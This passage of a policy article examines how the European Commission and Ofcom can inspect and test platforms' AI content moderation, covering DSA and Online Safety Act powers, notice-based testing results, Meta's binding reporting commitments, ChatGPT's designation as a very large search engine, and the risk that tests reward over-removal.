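Under Article 67, the Commission can also demand information from others, including the firms that audit the platform. For example, it could ask BDO how many cases the redacted passages in its report on X were based on.

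During an inspection under Article 69, officials may enter the company's premises, copy records, question staff and require explanations of its algorithms. If the Commission orders an inspection by formal decision, the company must submit to it, and national authorities must help the inspectors if the company resists. Under Article 72, the Commission can order access to databases and algorithms, appoint outside experts, and make a platform keep documents. A company that obstructs these measures or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover.

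The power to make platforms keep documents could matter a great deal for AI moderation, because nobody can rerun past decisions if the platform has deleted the prompt behind them. A prompt is fairly clearly a document, but it is less clear whether an old version of the model counts as one.

The DSA does not expressly allow the Commission to require a platform to run a new test. If the Commission's experts have access to the algorithm, they could presumably run posts through it themselves, but a platform might argue that access lets them inspect the algorithm but not experiment on it.

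Much of this technical work would fall to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), which opened in April 2023 and belongs to the European Commission's in-house research service. The Commission's *About ECAT* lists inspections of algorithmic systems and technical tests among the Centre's activities. The Centre supplies expertise to the Commission, which takes the legal decisions.

### Ofcom can order a test

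Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has more explicit powers. The *Online Safety Act 2023* allows it to require a company to generate information, and Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Gathering Guidance* confirms that this includes running tests. Ofcom can also make the company let an authorised person watch remotely, in real time, while a system operates or a test is carried out. Its demands must be proportionate to how it will use the information.

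Ofcom could send a platform 500 pairs of posts that differ only in the religion they mention, require it to run each pair 20 times, and watch some of the runs to check that the platform is using its live prompt and temperature. The results would bear directly on the platform's duty under the Online Safety Act to apply its terms on illegal content consistently.

It helps regulators to watch a system working rather than rely on the company's description of it. The company that runs the website OnlyFans told Ofcom that its age-estimation software required further proof from anyone who looked younger than 23, but the actual setting was 20. Ofcom fined it about £1 million in March 2025 under older rules for video-sharing sites. A company could just as easily misreport a moderation threshold.

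Ofcom can also commission a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert, to examine a possible breach. Section 104 also lets it commission a report to understand the risk of a future breach, but only if Ofcom considers that the company may be at risk of failing to comply. Ofcom either appoints the expert or approves the company's choice, and the company pays. Auditors' incentive to please their clients weakens the DSA's yearly audits, and Ofcom's control over the appointment removes much of that incentive. British financial regulators use the same arrangement, as the law firm Bristows notes in *Enforcement under the Online Safety Act*.

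| | European Commission | Ofcom |
|---|---|---|
| Demand an explanation of an algorithm | Yes, including how the platform tests it | Yes |
| Order the company to run a new test | Not expressly | Yes |
| See the system working | By ordering access or inspecting | Remotely, in real time |
| Use outside experts | Can appoint experts and auditors | Can commission a skilled person's report |
| Enter premises | Yes | Yes, in some cases without a warrant |

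### How regulators have used these powers

The Commission began sending platforms formal requests for information in October 2023. In January 2025, it ordered X to keep internal documents about changes to its recommendation algorithms, and requested access to some of X's technical interfaces so that it could examine content moderation and the spread of posts directly. The access it requested was close to what a real test would need. The Commission fined X that December for breaching other duties, so the fine does not show what it learned about X's moderation.

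In January 2025, the European Commission and Germany's Digital Services Coordinator held a "stress test" with large platforms before the German election. Company staff explained how they would respond to fictional scenarios. Such an exercise can show whether the right people know whom to contact, but it does not measure how a moderation model classifies content.

The clearest official test of what a platform lets through was a mystery shopping exercise on the online marketplace Temu. Shoppers found that customers were very likely to come across illegal products, such as unsafe baby toys. In July 2025, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding against Temu, based partly on this exercise. The same approach is harder to use on social networks, because posts have to be judged in context and can't be tested in a laboratory as toys can.

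In the UK, Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring its requests for information. No results from a moderation test ordered by Ofcom appear to be public.

### Test notices

In regulators' oldest method, trained reporters look for posts they consider illegal, report them to the platform, and record whether and how quickly it acts. This requires no access to the platform's systems.

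The Commission adopted this method after Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed a code of conduct on illegal hate speech in May 2016. Civil society groups and some public bodies reported posts over several weeks and sent their results to the Commission. The seventh round, in spring 2022, involved 36 organisations in 21 countries. They sent 3,634 notices, 2,765 through the channels open to ordinary users and 869 through channels for trusted reporters.

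| Results published | Notices reviewed within 24 hours | Reported posts removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| June 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 82% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 63% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 64% |

The early improvement is too large to be due to chance. The later decline is harder to interpret because the participating organisations and platforms changed between rounds. In 2022, YouTube removed about 90% of the posts reported to it and Twitter about 45%, so the overall removal rate depends a good deal on how many of the reports went to each platform.

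The samples were also too small for detailed comparisons. If the reporters had spread the 3,634 notices evenly over 21 countries and six platforms, there would have been about 29 for each platform in each country. At a removal rate of 64%, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points, even with a random sample of posts.

The removal rate from test notices measures how a platform responds to reports, not its recall. Reporters choose posts they have found, and their notices prompt the platform to look again. A platform could remove 90% of reported posts while its AI moderator misses nearly all the illegal posts that nobody reports. When a platform leaves a reported post up, it may have made a mistake or it may reasonably disagree with the reporter about the law.

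In January 2025, the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services integrated a revised code into the DSA. Its signatories, who include Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube, let a network of "monitoring reporters" check how they handle notices. They also promise to do their best to review at least two thirds of these notices within 24 hours. That target is slightly above the 64% measured in 2022 and well below the 90% measured in 2020. It covers only speed, so an AI moderator that answered every notice quickly could meet it even if half its decisions were wrong.

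Germany's tests had greater legal consequences. The youth protection organisation jugendschutz.net first used ordinary accounts to report illegal posts, so that platforms would not recognise the sender, and then used privileged accounts to report the posts that stayed up. In 2016, Facebook removed 46% of the posts reported by ordinary users, YouTube 10% and Twitter 1%. In early 2017, Facebook removed 39%, YouTube 90% and Twitter 1%. YouTube's rise within about half a year shows how fast a platform can change its response to reports, but it does not show whether YouTube also became better at finding illegal videos by itself.

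The German government cited the 2017 results when it proposed the Network Enforcement Act, which applied in full from 2018 until the DSA replaced it in 2024. Large platforms had to remove manifestly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and could be fined up to €50 million for systematic failures. But Facebook received the first major fine, €2 million in 2019, for understating the number of complaints in its transparency report. Regulators evidently find it easier to prove that a report is incomplete than that a platform systematically misjudges posts.

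### What the Commission tested at Meta

The Commission opened proceedings against Meta on 30 April 2024. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram made it too difficult to report illegal content. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Meta and TikTok found in breach of Digital Services Act*, the Commission objected to unnecessary steps and to "dark patterns", designs that could confuse or discourage users. The Commission also objected that users who appealed against a moderation decision could not explain their case or attach evidence. Meta denied breaking the law.

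The Commission examined forms and menus, which it could do without deciding whether any particular post was illegal. Its findings therefore contain no error rate for Meta's AI moderators.

Meta offered commitments, and the Commission made them legally binding on 30 November 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) lists the main changes:

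| Before | Promised |
|---|---|
| 11 to 20 clicks to reach the reporting tool | Two clicks |
| Users had to give a legal explanation | Users choose a category, such as fraud or illegal goods |
| Users typed in details Meta already had | Meta fills in the link and the name of signed-in users |
| Prompts to consult a lawyer before reporting | Meta removes such wording |
| No way to explain an appeal or support it with evidence | A text box and up to three attached files |

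Meta has four months, until about the end of March 2027. The European Commission promised to monitor compliance carefully in *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, but mentioned no outside examiner. By contrast, a Monitoring Trustee reports regularly on the commitments of the marketplace AliExpress, according to *Commission makes AliExpress commitments under Digital Services Act binding*. X must submit an audit of the measures in its action plan, according to *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*.

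Most of Meta's commitments hardly need an outside examiner, because anyone with an account can check them, for example by confirming that an action takes two clicks. If Meta breaks a commitment, the Commission can reopen the case and impose a fine.

It is much harder to check whether the new appeals process corrects more mistakes. Suppose users appeal 95 of every 1,000 removals and win 35% of the appeals, roughly as they did on Facebook in early 2025. Meta then restores about 33 posts. If the text box encourages twice as many people to appeal and 25% of them win, Meta restores about 48. The success rate falls even though Meta corrects more errors. The Commission should therefore track the number of restored posts and have experts judge a sample of rejected appeals.

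*Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) calls the improvements superficial. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing the case did not mean it had found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting. Martha Dimitratou's organisation, Repro Uncensored, has documented more than 360 complaints in EU countries this year. She wants Meta to explain who will review the attached evidence and how much of the review AI will do. The new upload button may change very little if an LLM reads the three files and a hurried employee approves its suggestion.

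The settlement could still improve the yearly audits. EY had withheld conclusions about some of Facebook's duties on notices and complaints because the Commission was investigating them. Ströbele Romero reports that no proceedings on Meta's moderation or appeals remain open, so the next auditor can't withhold conclusions for that reason. The Commission is still investigating deceptive advertising, disinformation, the visibility of political content, and the lack of a tool to follow election debates in real time.

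### What ChatGPT's designation makes auditable

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. The additional duties apply by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Its *Q&A audit reports under Digital Services Act* explains that a service's first audit report is due a year after its duties begin. ChatGPT's first report is therefore due in about January 2028 and may not be public until April that year.

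OpenAI's auditor will examine the same duties that other very large services have, such as reducing systemic risks, and can use OpenAI's testing environments. An auditor could repeat the Copilot study by asking ChatGPT the same election questions in all 24 official EU languages and comparing how often it refuses to answer.

Some refusals might not count. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million people who use ChatGPT's search function are only some of its EU users. If somebody asks how to register to vote and ChatGPT searches the web, the designation clearly covers the answer, but if it answers without searching, OpenAI could argue that the chat function is outside the designation. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. That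 seems the better reading, because users often can't choose, or even tell, whether ChatGPT will search.

The designation probably does not cover the models and moderation service that OpenAI offers to other companies. A social network that uses GPT to judge posts remains responsible for testing the result.

OpenAI must also assess risks before it introduces functions that are likely to affect them. These assessments may be more useful than the yearly audit, since OpenAI could replace its model several times before April 2028.

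### Do official tests encourage platforms to remove lawful speech?

US officials have attacked the DSA as censorship. Brendan Carr, who chairs the US communications regulator, said in March 2025 that it was incompatible with America's free-speech tradition. President Trump has threatened higher tariffs on countries whose digital rules "discriminate" against American companies, as The Irish Times reported. In December 2025, the State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans, including the leaders of HateAid, a German organisation that reports illegal posts as a trusted flagger.

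Critics have a serious point that these tests can reward platforms for removing too much. Reporters traditionally flag only posts they consider illegal, so a platform can get a perfect score by removing everything anyone reports. A platform that uses AI moderation can do this just by lowering the threshold for removal.

A 2024 study by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, suggests that platforms remove a lot of lawful speech. Legal experts reviewed comments that had disappeared from Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden, and judged between 87.5% and 99.7% of them lawful. The study does not prove that regulators caused the removals, because platforms may delete lawful spam and insults under their own rules, and page owners and users delete comments too.

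The best reply is to test for wrongful removals as well. Suppose a regulator tests two platforms with 500 illegal posts and 500 lawful ones that look similar, such as posts quoting a slur to condemn it:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Illegal posts removed, out of 500 | 450 | 490 |
| Lawful posts removed, out of 500 | 50 | 300 |

A traditional test would rank B first because it removes 98% of the unlawful posts, compared with 90% for A. The full test shows that B also removes 60% of the lawful posts, compared with 10% for A.

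The DSA requires platforms to stop processing notices from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones, and this could include testers who report lawful posts as illegal. The regulator therefore has to run the lawful half of the test in a test environment or agree on an exemption with the platform. Ofcom's power to order tests suits this design.

The regulator would still have to decide which posts are lawful, and critics do not trust it to do so. In July 2025, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published material from a Commission workshop that treated the words "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. In the workshop's scenario, the words accompanied an image that called a woman in a headscarf a terrorist. The committee was right that the phrase alone is ordinary political speech, but the example shows how much context can change its meaning. A regulator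 could reduce this distrust by using cases that courts have already decided, publishing them after the test and leaving out those on which independent lawyers disagree. Since national laws differ, it would need a separate set of cases for each country.

The Meta case also complicates the charge of censorship, because easier reporting will probably lead to more removals, including some wrongful ones, while better appeals should restore more lawful posts. The Commission can examine both effects in its evaluation of the DSA, which covers notices and complaints. According to *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*, it is collecting evidence until 22 January 2027 and aims to finish the evaluation by November 2027.

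### Too few experts?

When the Centre for Algorithmic Transparency opened, the Commission planned to give it about 30 to 40 staff, according to SwissCore's *Big Tech algorithms are now under close observation*. The centre's staff help supervise more than two dozen services, some of which employ thousands of engineers. Ofcom had more than 400 people working on online safety by 2024, but the British law covers an estimated 100,000 services.

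*EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (Euronews, September 2026) reported a proposal for a separate EU agency to enforce the bloc's digital rules. An agency might recruit specialists more freely. It could also be less exposed to political pressure than the Commission, which enforces the DSA against American companies while negotiating tariffs with the American government. But setting it up would take years and would not by itself increase the number of people who know how to test language models.

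Finding qualified people may be a bigger obstacle than the labelling itself. Labelling the earlier sample twice in all 24 languages would take less than one person's working year, but the work requires people who know both the language and the national law in each case, and engineers who can tell whether the platform is showing them the model it really uses. The Commission can hire both groups as outside experts.

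Speed may be a bigger problem for regulators than staff size. The Commission took 31 months from opening the Meta case to securing binding promises about clicks, a text box and attachments. Some of that time was needed to protect Meta's right to defend itself, and more staff would not have shortened it. But a regulator that tested an AI moderator at the same pace would publish its findings long after the platform had replaced the model. It could avoid some of this delay by running a fixed set of tests on all the large platforms every few months, without waiting until it suspects one of breaking the law.
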